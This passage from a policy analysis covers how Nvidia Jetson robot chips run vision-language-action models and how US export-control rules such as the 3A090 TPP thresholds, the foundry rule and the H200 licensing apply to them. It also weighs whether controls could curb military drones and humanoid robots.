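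Action models can hide much of their delay by predicting many movements at once. Suppose each call to a model produces 50 movements and the robot carries out 20 a second, so one call covers 2.5 seconds. If a call takes 0.4 seconds, the robot can start the next one when 0.4 seconds of movements remain, without pausing. A slow chip can keep up as long as each call takes less time than the movements it produces, which last 2.5 seconds in this example.

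The drawback is a slower reaction. In this example, each new batch of movements is based on a picture that is already 0.4 seconds old when the batch begins, and the robot may carry out the last movement more than two seconds later. The delay matters for objects that move, but hardly for a cup on a table.

*VLALagBench* (2026) measured the effect of a 200-millisecond delay in simulation, with a target moving at 10 centimetres a second. The model π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of attempts when the robot stopped to wait for each answer and in 81.5% when it kept moving while the model computed. MolmoAct2's success rate rose from 57% to 92%. Both models succeed about 97% of the time in the original versions of the tasks, where the objects stay still. Delay explains only part of the difference, because success also fell when the researchers merely placed the objects in unfamiliar positions.

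### How many movements a chip can produce

Some VLAs generate a movement one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. A movement of a single arm usually takes seven tokens, each giving one number: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. As with language models, the chip rereads all the weights for each token, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate movements.

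A model with 7 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 7 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to produce each token. The T5000 module (Thor) reads 273 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 26 milliseconds. A movement that requires seven tokens takes at least 179 milliseconds, which limits the robot to 5.6 movements a second. The Orin NX reads 102 gigabytes a second, so each token takes about 69 milliseconds and the limit is 2.1 movements a second.

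A real robot will be slower than this, because the calculation leaves out the time to process camera images and assumes full use of the bandwidth, which no program achieves. But the calculation is close for the part it covers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed a model called VLA-0 on a T5000 in *VLA-HWBench*. Its 3.75 billion weights at 16 bits take up 7.5 gigabytes, so the calculated minimum is about 27 milliseconds per token, and the measurements work out at about 30. VLA-0 writes its movements as decimal digits and needs 208 tokens per call, so each call took 6.3 seconds.

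The table applies the same calculation to other models. Each entry is the maximum number of movements per second, at seven tokens per movement.

| Model | Data read per token | T5000 (Thor) | AGX Orin | Orin NX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 16-bit | 14 GB | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 billion weights, 8-bit | 7 GB | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion weights, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 11 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
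| 2 billion weights, 4-bit | 1 GB | 39 | 29 | 15 |

*Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) states that safe handling of objects in a changing environment takes at least 10 to 20 updates a second. The 7-billion-weight model reaches that range only on the T5000 at 4 bits, while the smaller model reaches it on all three modules. Compression can increase speed more than a better chip does. The larger model runs faster at 4 bits on an AGX Orin than at 8 bits on a T5000.

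A robot's model can be compressed with little loss of accuracy. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reduced the weights of π0.5 to 2 bits and tested it on a real arm in three tasks, including stacking a cup and putting a lemon in a bin. The compressed model succeeded in 58 of 75 trials, against 59 for the original. Its weights shrank from 6.5 gigabytes to 1.6, and on a Thor it used 3.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 6.7, so it would in principle fit on an 8-gigabyte Orin Nano. It ran only slightly faster, at least on the desktop card that drove the arm, where the time per call fell from 82 to 75 milliseconds.

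Other shortcuts lower a robot's success rate more. *TrailBlazer-R* (2026) speeds up token-by-token models by predicting movements in advance and accepting those that are close enough. With a tolerance of 10 millimetres, two models ran about 1.5 times as fast and succeeded almost as often as before. With 20 millimetres, they ran more than twice as fast, but their success rates fell to 71% and 83%.

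A developer can also avoid the token-by-token method. Models such as π0 and π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them into a batch of movements in about ten steps, each using a small part of the model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, for a batch of 50 movements, this is about 100 times as fast as generating every token. The ceilings in the table therefore apply only to the token-by-token method, and a company limited to slow chips has a strong reason to choose a different one.

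### What researchers have measured on Jetson modules

Jetson Thor is faster than its predecessor, Orin, but how much faster depends on the model and the software. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested both chips with MolmoAct-7B, which generates written reasoning before the robot's movements. Each step took 20 to 30 seconds, 200 to 300 times the researchers' target of 100 milliseconds. Thor can do five times as much arithmetic per second as Orin but ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, which is close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths.

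*Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) reports a larger difference. The model tested, π0, took 921 milliseconds per call on an AGX Orin, 818 on Huawei's Ascend 310P, 246 on a Thor and 102 on an RTX 4090. Thor was 3.7 times as fast as Orin, perhaps because π0 spends less of its time on the steps that memory bandwidth limits.

Better software can make more difference than a new generation of hardware. Yang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, started with a standard version of π0.5 that updated the robot's movements 0.7 times a second on an Orin and 2.2 times on a Thor. They rewrote the program to cut wasted time between steps, and trained a small extra model to predict how the scene would change, so that the robot could skip the slow interpretation of the image when little was happening. These changes raised the rate to 10.3 updates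 a second on the Orin and 16.4 on the Thor. The Orin with the new software was almost five times as fast as the Thor with the old software.

The same team tested how speed affects success, with a real robot that had to pick up a piece of clothing, fold it and put it away. They gave each step ten attempts:

| Computer and software | Picking up | Folding | Putting away |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
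| Jetson Orin, simple software | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Jetson Orin, improved software | 10 | 8 | 9 |

With simple software, the robot failed every folding attempt on the slower chip. Improved software raised its successes from zero to eight out of ten, matching its results with the desktop card. Ten attempts per step are too few to detect a small loss, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be due to luck.

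Xu and colleagues ran 18 open models on a T5000, in 19 configurations. Without special optimisation, a call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, and ten of the configurations kept up with a simulated robot that carries out 20 movements a second. The number of weights explained only 9% of the variation in call time. The number of times a model had to run in sequence to produce its movements mattered more. Faster software and 4-bit weights cut the time for π0.5 from 318 milliseconds to 44.

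Their study also contains the best evidence that Jetson is hard to replace. The researchers ran the same models on an AMD processor with 94% of the Jetson T5000's memory bandwidth. For π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.7, the T5000 was 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the AMD processor before optimisation and 5.7 to 7.8 times as fast afterwards, because the best optimisations exist only for Jetson. So far, they exist for only those two of the 18 models. Some of what a robot maker would lose without Jetson is therefore software, which engineers could in time write for other chips.

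Robots that do only one job can manage with a much less powerful chip. Singh and colleagues ran their two-armed robot entirely on the Orin Nano, Nvidia's entry-level module. They trained a model with 53 million weights on 100 demonstrations of one task, picking up a beanbag with both arms and placing it in a marked area. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials at full precision, 18 of 20 at 16 bits and 19 of 20 at 8 bits. Lowering the precision cut the time per call from 114 milliseconds to 13, but even the slowest version was fast enough because each call produced ten seconds of movements. A second kind of model, trained on the same demonstrations, failed all ten trials, which they attribute to insufficient training rather than to the chip.

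A model doesn't necessarily lose accuracy on a smaller computer. *CT-VAM* (2026) reports running the same trained manipulation model on a desktop card and on an Orin NX. After conversion for the Orin NX, its joint movements differed from the original model's by an average of 0.26% of their usual range.

Most of these results come from simulations or tabletop lab tests with stationary objects, and robot makers choose which tasks to publish. The evidence supports the claim that Orin-class chips can run useful robot models, but it is much weaker on how such robots perform outdoors, around people or against an opponent.

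### Robots that run locally and robots that use a server

Companies differ on where to run their largest models. Figure runs both layers of its Helix model on two low-power graphics processors inside the robot. It can do this partly because the 7-billion-weight planner produces one summary per pass instead of generating movements token by token. The company says its robots picked up thousands of household objects they had never encountered, but it gives no failure rate.

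Figure was later one of the first customers for Thor. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in a press release by NVIDIA (2025) that the development of capable humanoids "hinges on our ability to run powerful AI models directly on the robot". Adcock is not impartial, since he was speaking for a customer in its supplier's press release, but Figure's engineering choices are consistent with what he said.

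Google DeepMind offers both approaches. Vishwanathan and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, write that its earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 relies on powerful servers and runs only basic control loops on the robot. Google DeepMind (2025) released a separate model that runs on the robot, for uses that can't tolerate delay or lack a reliable connection. Parada (2026) announced its successor, On-Device 2, which can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Parada calls On-Device 2 the company's "most efficient" VLA and the larger Gemini Robotics 2 its "most advanced", which suggests that running locally still means giving up some ability.

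*VLA Handover* (2026) measured that loss in simulation. A small model on the robot did most of the work and handed over to a larger model on a server when it seemed likely to fail. On one set of tasks, the success rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than with the server model alone. But when the server model worked alone, raising the network delay from 0.1 to 1 second made tasks take 3.6 to 5 seconds longer and lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 5.5 points.

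With a good network, a server is often the better choice. Jiang and colleagues calculate that π0 would respond sooner running on an RTX 4090 reached over WiFi than on a Thor inside the robot. Their figures are theoretical best cases, and they found that well-written software reaches 73% to 83% of them. The server's advantage grows with larger models. A version of π0 with 9 billion weights would run at most 3.9 times a second on a Thor. A version with 81 billion would not fit on a Thor but could run almost ten times a second on one of Nvidia's data-centre processors.

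Civil users can get around a chip ban by moving the computation from the robot to a server, but armed forces mostly cannot. A Chinese factory that could not buy Thor modules could put a server in the next room and connect its robots by WiFi, whereas a drone unit could not count on having a connection.

### Which tasks need a fast chip

The table ranks tasks roughly by the computing they require. The hardware column shows what a system has worked on, which may be more than the task needs. For example, a result on an AGX Orin doesn't show that a cheaper module would have failed.

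| Task | Size of model | Hardware and speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an object already in view | About 3 million weights | About 0.3 trillion operations a second, for 30 images a second | Calculation below |
| Balance and joint control | 10 million | Onboard computer, 1,000 times a second | Figure |
| One rehearsed handling task | 53 million | Orin Nano, 13–114 milliseconds per call | Singh and colleagues |
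| Camera-based navigation | – | AGX Orin, 3 times a second | *Ordinal Neural Collapse* |
| Steering a drone with a vision-language model | – | AGX Orin, 20 times a second | *LiteVLA-H* |
| General-purpose handling of objects | About 4 billion | AGX Orin, 10 times a second; Thor, 16 times | Yang and colleagues |
| Reasoning in words before each movement | 7 billion | Orin and Thor, 20–30 seconds per step | Vishwanathan and colleagues |

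Following a target is the military task that matters most for today's small drones. An operator picks the target on a screen, and the drone keeps it in view by itself if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. The smallest version of YOLOv8, a popular open-source program for finding objects in images, performs about 9 billion operations per image, or roughly 0.3 trillion a second at 30 images a second. The original Jetson Nano of 2019 had enough rated capacity for that, and today's Orin Nano has over 100 times as much.

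Finding and identifying targets without an operator is harder, because the program has to search larger images and tell a tank from a tractor or a decoy. But a program that needed 100 times as much computing would still just fit within the Orin Nano's rated speed. Chips run real programs below their rated speed, so a drone might need the next module up. Good training images, a good camera and testing in bad weather probably matter more than a faster chip at this level.

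Camera-based navigation lets a machine find its way without a satellite signal. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) describes a ground robot that steered by camera using an AGX Orin. It made three decisions a second while moving at half a metre a second, so it travelled about 17 centimetres between decisions. At that rate, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover almost 7 metres between decisions, so it would need a faster program or other sensors. Cheaper hardware can be enough for slow machines. *Cutting the Cord* (Shaw, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed wheeled robot, built for less than $1,300, that maps its surroundings, navigates and handles objects with only an Orin Nano on board.

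Systems that interpret language need more powerful chips. *EdgeVLN* (2026) describes a compressed model that follows written directions through a building and runs on an Orin NX. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) comes closest to a military use among these studies. Its model runs on an AGX Orin and guides a drone, producing a steering command in 51 milliseconds, or about 20 times a second. When it also describes the scene in two or three sentences, it takes 154 to 165 milliseconds. A reconnaissance drone could send such a description over a radio link too weak for video, though a drone doesn't need one to hit a target.

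General-purpose handling of objects is the first task in the ranking that strains an Orin. Small models can do part of it, and *LiteVLA-Edge* (2026) reports one that responds in 150 milliseconds on an AGX Orin. The same paper describes OpenVLA, a well-known model with 7 billion weights, as too large for low-power robots and says it needs a desktop graphics card. A larger model helps a robot cope with unfamiliar objects and instructions, but larger models run short of memory and bandwidth.

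### What a cap on chip performance would affect

A cap that excluded only Thor would mostly affect humanoids and other general-purpose robots. Their makers would fall back on the AGX Orin, which has half Thor's memory and, in the tests above, between about a quarter and three quarters of its speed. They could recover some of the loss with better software, smaller models or a server. Because the cap would apply to each chip rather than each robot, they could also install two modules, one for each layer of the software, as Figure did with its two processors. That would add cost and weight and drain the battery faster.

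If the cap also excluded the AGX Orin, it would hurt general-purpose robots much more. The Orin NX has half the AGX Orin's bandwidth and a quarter of its memory, so a 7-billion-weight model that writes out its movements could produce at most four a second, even at 4 bits. Robots that do one rehearsed job and most camera-guided drones would be largely unaffected. EconoTimes says controls might cover Jetson Orin but doesn't specify which modules, and the range extends from modules that can only just run a general-purpose model down to ones that can still easily follow a target.

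A cap on chip performance would stop drones from following targets only if it were set below the computing power of ordinary smartphones, which is impractical. Russia has used Jetson modules in weapons, but that shows only that the modules are convenient, not that the weapons need them. A ban could still make such weapons more expensive or delay them while engineers adapt their software to another chip.

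A cap would most affect a military ability that armed forces don't yet have, the use of humanoid robots in place of soldiers. The Chinese writers whom Sobolik quotes hope that humanoids will take over complex tasks and street fighting. Such a robot would have to open doors, climb over rubble and handle unfamiliar objects without a reliable link to a server, and the general-purpose models that come closest to this strain current modules. The case for chip controls is therefore stronger if the aim is to slow the development of ground robots than if it is to weaken today's drones.

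How long a cap on exported chips would hold robots back depends on how large their models need to be. Vishwanathan and colleagues expect general-purpose robots to need between 10 and 100 billion weights, and their simulations show that even hypothetical modules with several times today's bandwidth would be too slow for models of that size. If they are right, the best available chip will matter more each year. Results from Yang and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues suggest that the chip may matter less, since new software made π0.5 seven to fifteen times as fast on hardware already on sale. GR00T N1.7 became only 2.6 times as fast. If models of a few billion weights turn out to be good enough, a chip that the cap allows today may be fast enough within a few years.

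## What the US rules measure, and where robot chips fall

US law defines an advanced AI chip mainly by numerical thresholds. Nvidia's Orin modules fall well below these, but the newer T5000 (Thor) meets them. Thor is not controlled because the law exempts chips of its speed unless they are for data centres. Removing that exemption would bring Thor under control, but not any Orin module. To control Orin, officials would have to lower the thresholds or write a different kind of rule.

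### How the law counts computing power

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the choice of format makes little difference to TPP.

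The exporter has to add up the theoretical peak speeds of all the chip's processing units for dense models, in whichever number format gives the highest score. For the T5000, 517 trillion 8-bit operations per second give a TPP of about 4,140. Its 4-bit rating, halved to remove the effect of sparsity, gives the same TPP.

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could link many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to match the performance of a controlled chip.

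Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List combines the two measures in two paragraphs:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporting chips in either paragraph to China generally requires a licence. The limits apply to each chip separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) confirmed this when a company asked how the limits relate to an older one on whole computers.

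### Why BIS dropped the test of link speed

The original rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing speed but with links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It later did much the same with the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later explained that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it replaced the old test with TPP and density. The change also addressed exporters' complaints that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them. In one reply to those exporters, the bureau said it was keeping the link-speed measure, but the entry it put into force does not include it.

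No Jetson would have met the old test, because none has links anywhere near that fast. A robot chip can meet the new test on its arithmetic performance alone.

### Where each chip falls

The table applies the current definitions to three data-centre chips and three Jetson modules. The density figures for the data-centre chips use an area of 814 square millimetres because all three are versions of the same piece of silicon.

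| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillions/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s | Paragraph a |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 GB/s | Paragraph a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s | Just below both paragraphs |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 517 | 4,140 | At least 4.8 | 273 GB/s | Meets a or b, but exempt |
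| Jetson AGX Orin | 138 | 1,100 | Not needed | 205 GB/s | Below both |
| Jetson Orin NX | 78 | 628 | Not needed | 102 GB/s | Below both |

Thor's density depends on its area, which has not been confirmed. If the chip is smaller than about 699 square millimetres, its density exceeds 5.92 and it meets paragraph a. A larger chip would still meet paragraph b, because lithography machines print at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, which means a single piece of silicon with Thor's TPP has a density of at least 4.8. Thor therefore meets one definition or the other whatever its area, and only the exemption for chips outside data centres keeps it free of the controls.

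If the slower T3000's advertised 865 teraflops is a sparse figure, like the T5000's, its TPP is about 1,730. That is just above the minimum of 1,600, so its classification would depend on the area of its silicon.

No Orin scores high enough for density to matter. A limit would have to fall below 1,100 to cover the AGX Orin, below 628 for the Orin NX and below 268 for the Orin Nano. The 2019 Jetson Nano scores about 8. So if EconoTimes is right that officials are considering controls on the Nano and Orin families, covering them would take more than a small change to 3A090.

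TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth. The T5000's TPP is 75% higher than the H20's, but the H20 reads its memory almost 15 times as fast, which makes it far better at running large language models. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 without changing 3A090. It wrote to Nvidia, requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The T5000's memory bandwidth is too low for that letter to cover it, but a similar letter could name Jetson products without any change to the thresholds.

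### The data-centre test

A note to 3A090 exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The note doesn't define that phrase. Nvidia designs Thor for machines that run on batteries and markets it to robot makers, so the exemption fairly clearly covers it. A chip sold for both robots and servers would be harder to classify.

The exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card for gamers that researchers often compare with Jetson, has a TPP of about 5,285, so the 2023 rule covered it even though it isn't mainly bought for data centres. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China that scores just under 4,800. The same rule created an exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, that lets sellers of some controlled chips notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

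A 16% increase in speed would put Thor over the limit of 4,800 TPP, and in 2024 Nvidia raised the Orin Nano's rating by 68% with a software update. The T5000's TPP is almost four times the AGX Orin's. If the next generation brings even a small part of such a gain, Nvidia's best robot module will pass the limit and lose the exemption without any new rule. Nvidia would then have to slow the module down for China, as it did with the graphics card, or ask for permission to sell it there. Much of the dispute over Jetson may therefore be about whether BIS should act now or wait for the next generation to exceed the existing limit.

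### How Jetson is classified

US exporters normally classify their own products, so Nvidia initially decides which entry applies to a Jetson. Outside 3A090, the most likely entries are 3A991.p, which covers less advanced chips that do at least 8 trillion operations a second; 4A994.l, which covers computers containing them; and 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. An ordinary civilian sale to China needs no licence under any of the three.

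Moving Jetson's main chip into 3A090 would also affect the products built around it, because a related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security refused a company's request to exempt civilian products with only one such chip, because exporters could then get around the control by mounting the chip on a board. 4A090 would almost certainly cover a Jetson module or developer kit.

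A finished robot might not be controlled under 4A090. BIS told the same exporters that 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers and doesn't cover, for example, DNA sequencing machines. It classifies such machines by their function, even if they contain a controlled chip. On that reasoning, an American company might be allowed to ship a warehouse robot to China but not a spare computer for it. BIS could close this gap only by extending the control to robots themselves.

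### Rules that depend on the buyer

Several rules already restrict Jetson sales to China regardless of TPP. The military end-use rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that certain listed products are for a Chinese military purpose or buyer. The list includes the three entries that most likely cover Jetson. "Military purpose" includes building a part into a weapon and helping to develop, produce or maintain one. Military buyers include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence agencies and companies whose work supports military uses. BIS refuses these licence applications by default.

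Under these rules, an exporter needs a licence if it knows a module will go into a weapon, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability or deliberately avoiding finding out. But a distributor who sells 200 modules to an unknown trading company, with no reason for suspicion, has probably broken no law even if the modules end up in drones.

A separate rule covers long-range drones and missiles. An exporter needs a licence to sell any product that it knows will help China develop, make or use a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres. Small attack drones fly much shorter distances, so the military end-use rule matters more for them. BIS is much stricter on exports to Russia and requires a licence for almost any chip, including in civilian sales.

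The Entity List identifies companies by name, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close that gap with a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It soon suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension" (BIS, 2025). If the suspension ended on schedule, sellers of Jetson now have to check their Chinese customers' owners as well as their names.

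BIS acknowledged a weakness of rules based on the buyer in 2023, when it wrote that China's policy of military-civil fusion had made it much harder for exporters and the government to identify purely civilian sales. This was one of its reasons for controlling data-centre chips by performance, and supporters of chip controls can make the same argument about robot chips.

### The foundry rule

In January 2025, BIS reversed the usual assumption for chips that a foundry, or contract manufacturer, makes to another company's design. The foundry must now presume that any such chip made on a process of about 16 nanometres or finer belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres. A slow robot chip from an unknown designer is therefore treated as a controlled data-centre chip until someone shows that it isn't one.

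The Bureau of Industry and Security gave practical reasons for this. Designers who want to evade the controls can lie about a chip's performance, and a foundry can't easily work out the real figure from a design file and is sometimes barred by contract from trying. The older guidance told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors, but a chip with fewer can exceed the TPP limit. A designer could also order a piece of silicon with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. The foundry does know which manufacturing process it used, and it can determine the transistor count with the packaging company.

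There are three ways to overcome the presumption. The chip's designer can have BIS approval or meet its conditions for trusted status. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China, and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or a BIS-approved packaging company can confirm the transistor count. The limit will rise for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-centre processors. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it will be 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

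Nvidia is on the approved list, so the rule hardly affects Jetson. Orin has roughly 20 billion transistors, so few that even an unknown designer could get a similar chip through. The rule matters more for small companies with ambitious designs. Until recently, most designers in Taiwan and in a group of allied and partner countries had trusted status if they gave the foundry certain information to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). To keep that status, they now have to apply for approval by 31 December 2026, a deadline that BIS (2026) moved from 13 April. Trusted status then lasts 180 days from the application, unless BIS approves the company. A young robot-chip company in one of these countries could therefore need US government approval to keep its easiest route through a foundry, even if it never sells a data-centre chip. The rule mainly targets designers in China and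 their front companies.

### The January 2026 rule and the H200

President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China also covered AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It was the administration's second such reversal in a year. The first was to let H20 sales resume three months after halting them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

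The rule that carried out the December decision took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X falls just within these limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The chips still need a licence for China, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

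The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the US when the rule came out, and American customers will not have to wait longer because of the exports.
- Production for China will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments to China are at most half of what US customers have received.
- The buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
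- An independent laboratory in the US tests samples from each shipment before it leaves.

BIS expected these changes to add about 100 licence applications a year. The system is meant for a few very large sales to buyers that officials can investigate. The US also raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Because the chips are made abroad and have to pass through an American laboratory, a tariff lets the government collect its share.

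Nvidia has since given up those sales, but the January rule still allows other companies to apply. Nvidia could also return to the market without a new decision from BIS.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), keeps much of that position but requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

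"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings. Operators who already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

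None of this restricts Jetson. The rule counts only chips in 3A090 and related entries, so a data centre could install any number of T5000s without reaching the limit. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries uses the same entries, so it doesn't affect Jetson distributors there. The rule could still affect Chinese robot makers if they rent large clusters abroad to train the models their robots run, and the exemption for recommendation systems wouldn't help them.

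The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS does not usually attribute its rules to other parts of the government. This may matter for Jetson, because the officials who are considering controls on it need not be at the Commerce Department. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so supporters of robot-chip controls can formally ask for them.

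### Bills in Congress

The main congressional proposals on chip exports use the definitions in the existing rules, so most of them don't cover robot chips either. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require chips to have a way of verifying their location. Its original text applied to products in 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, so it would not cover Jetson as long as the data-centre exemption lasts.

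Representative Mast's bill would let Congress review sales of chips at least as capable as the H20. The T5000 would need review if capability were measured by TPP, on which it exceeds the H20, but not if it were measured by memory bandwidth, on which it falls far short. Lawmakers thinking only of data centres could cover Thor by accident if they used TPP alone and left out an exemption like the one in 3A090.

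Morales noted that another bill was pending in the Senate when the November rule came out. Each of these bills must pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 or start again in the next one. Its supporters could avoid this by attaching it to another bill that passes in time, such as the annual defence bill.

### Would it be incoherent to ban Jetson and license the H200?

A critic of the Jetson proposal can point out that the H200 has almost four times the T5000's TPP, as the table above shows, and that the government is willing to consider allowing its sale to China. If the aim is to limit China's computing power, banning the T5000 makes little sense alongside that policy, and banning the Orin Nano makes even less.

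BIS could avoid the contradiction by treating robot chips at least as generously as the H200. The January rule covers "less advanced chips" as well as the H200. If BIS moved Jetson into 3A090 and changed nothing else, the T5000 would be slow enough for case-by-case review.

In practice, Jetson would have trouble meeting the conditions. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the US. BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments to China from other countries, and distributors around the world sell Jetson. The slower T2000, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, was not on sale when the January rule came out, so the rule, read literally, would exclude it. Chinese customers may well also buy more than half as many modules as American customers do. An H200 shipped from California could therefore get case-by-case review, while a $299 module shipped from a Singapore warehouse would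 almost certainly be refused. This could happen without BIS intending it, because rules for a few expensive processors would be applied to a cheap part with thousands of buyers.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that the two products are dangerous in different ways. An H200 needs far too much power for a small drone, but a Jetson can become part of the weapon. The conditions on H200 sales also depend on a buyer who stays in one place, keeps records and screens its users, while a module can cross a border unnoticed inside a machine. A government could reasonably allow supervised sales of the more powerful product and block sales of the weaker one if it could not supervise them. Many supporters would add that the H200 decision was a mistake and does not justify allowing Jetson sales.

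This reply is convincing for weapons but much weaker for civilian robots. A Chinese factory could run its robots from a licensed H200 instead, so refusing it the T5000 would mostly cause extra expense and inconvenience.

The reply also changes the reason for the controls. BIS has justified 3A090 mainly by the uses of powerful chips in large numbers, such as training models and designing weapons. When a commenter objected in 2023 that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips, BIS conceded that "certain" weapons might not need the most advanced ones and pointed instead to hypersonic missiles and supercomputers. Its 2025 foundry rule mentions autonomous weapons, but as something that large AI models could improve. To control Jetson consistently, BIS would have to argue that the computer on board a machine is itself a danger. TPP does not measure that danger, because a T5000 has the same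 score whether it folds laundry or guides a missile.

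## Whether rules made for training chips can work for robot chips

Controls on training chips can succeed even when some chips get through, because training a leading AI model takes many thousands of them at once. A drone, however, needs only one robot chip. BIS could rewrite its rules to cover robot chips, but the new rules would be much harder to enforce. Any performance limit low enough to cover the cheapest Jetsons would also cover phones and laptops.

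### Why leaks matter more for robot chips

Training chips go to a few buyers in huge orders. According to the think tank IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s in early 2025 for over $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. Buyers also want to keep the chips together, because large sites are more efficient. IFP calculated that the three companies would have had to spread their order over about 500 data centres to stay below the US limit for supercomputers. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw up to 7 megawatts, about as much as 6,000 American homes, and cooling adds to that.

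Jetson modules cost between $299 and $2,999, and their buyers range from students to car makers. NVIDIA says more than 2 million developers use its robotics technology. In July 2026 it named 15 companies that already sell systems based on Thor. Several are Chinese, including Seeed Studio in Shenzhen. Such companies build modules into boards and small computers and sell them to robot makers, who then sell the robots. By the time someone switches a robot on, its module may have had three or four owners and is hard to track.

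Suppose a ban stops 95% of sales. A laboratory that planned to train a model on 10,000 chips gets 500, so its training run takes at least 20 times as long. Now suppose Chinese companies would have bought 200,000 robot modules a year, including 5,000 that the armed forces needed. The same ban lets 10,000 through, twice what the armed forces need. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever military demand is a small part of the market. A ban that some chips get past would do far more to slow the civil robot industry than to keep chips out of weapons.

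Even bulky products get past export controls. In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed reports of smuggling by pointing out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs "nearly two tonnes", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). But on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them. Nvidia's T5000 robot module measures only 100 by 87 millimetres, so dozens would fit in a backpack.

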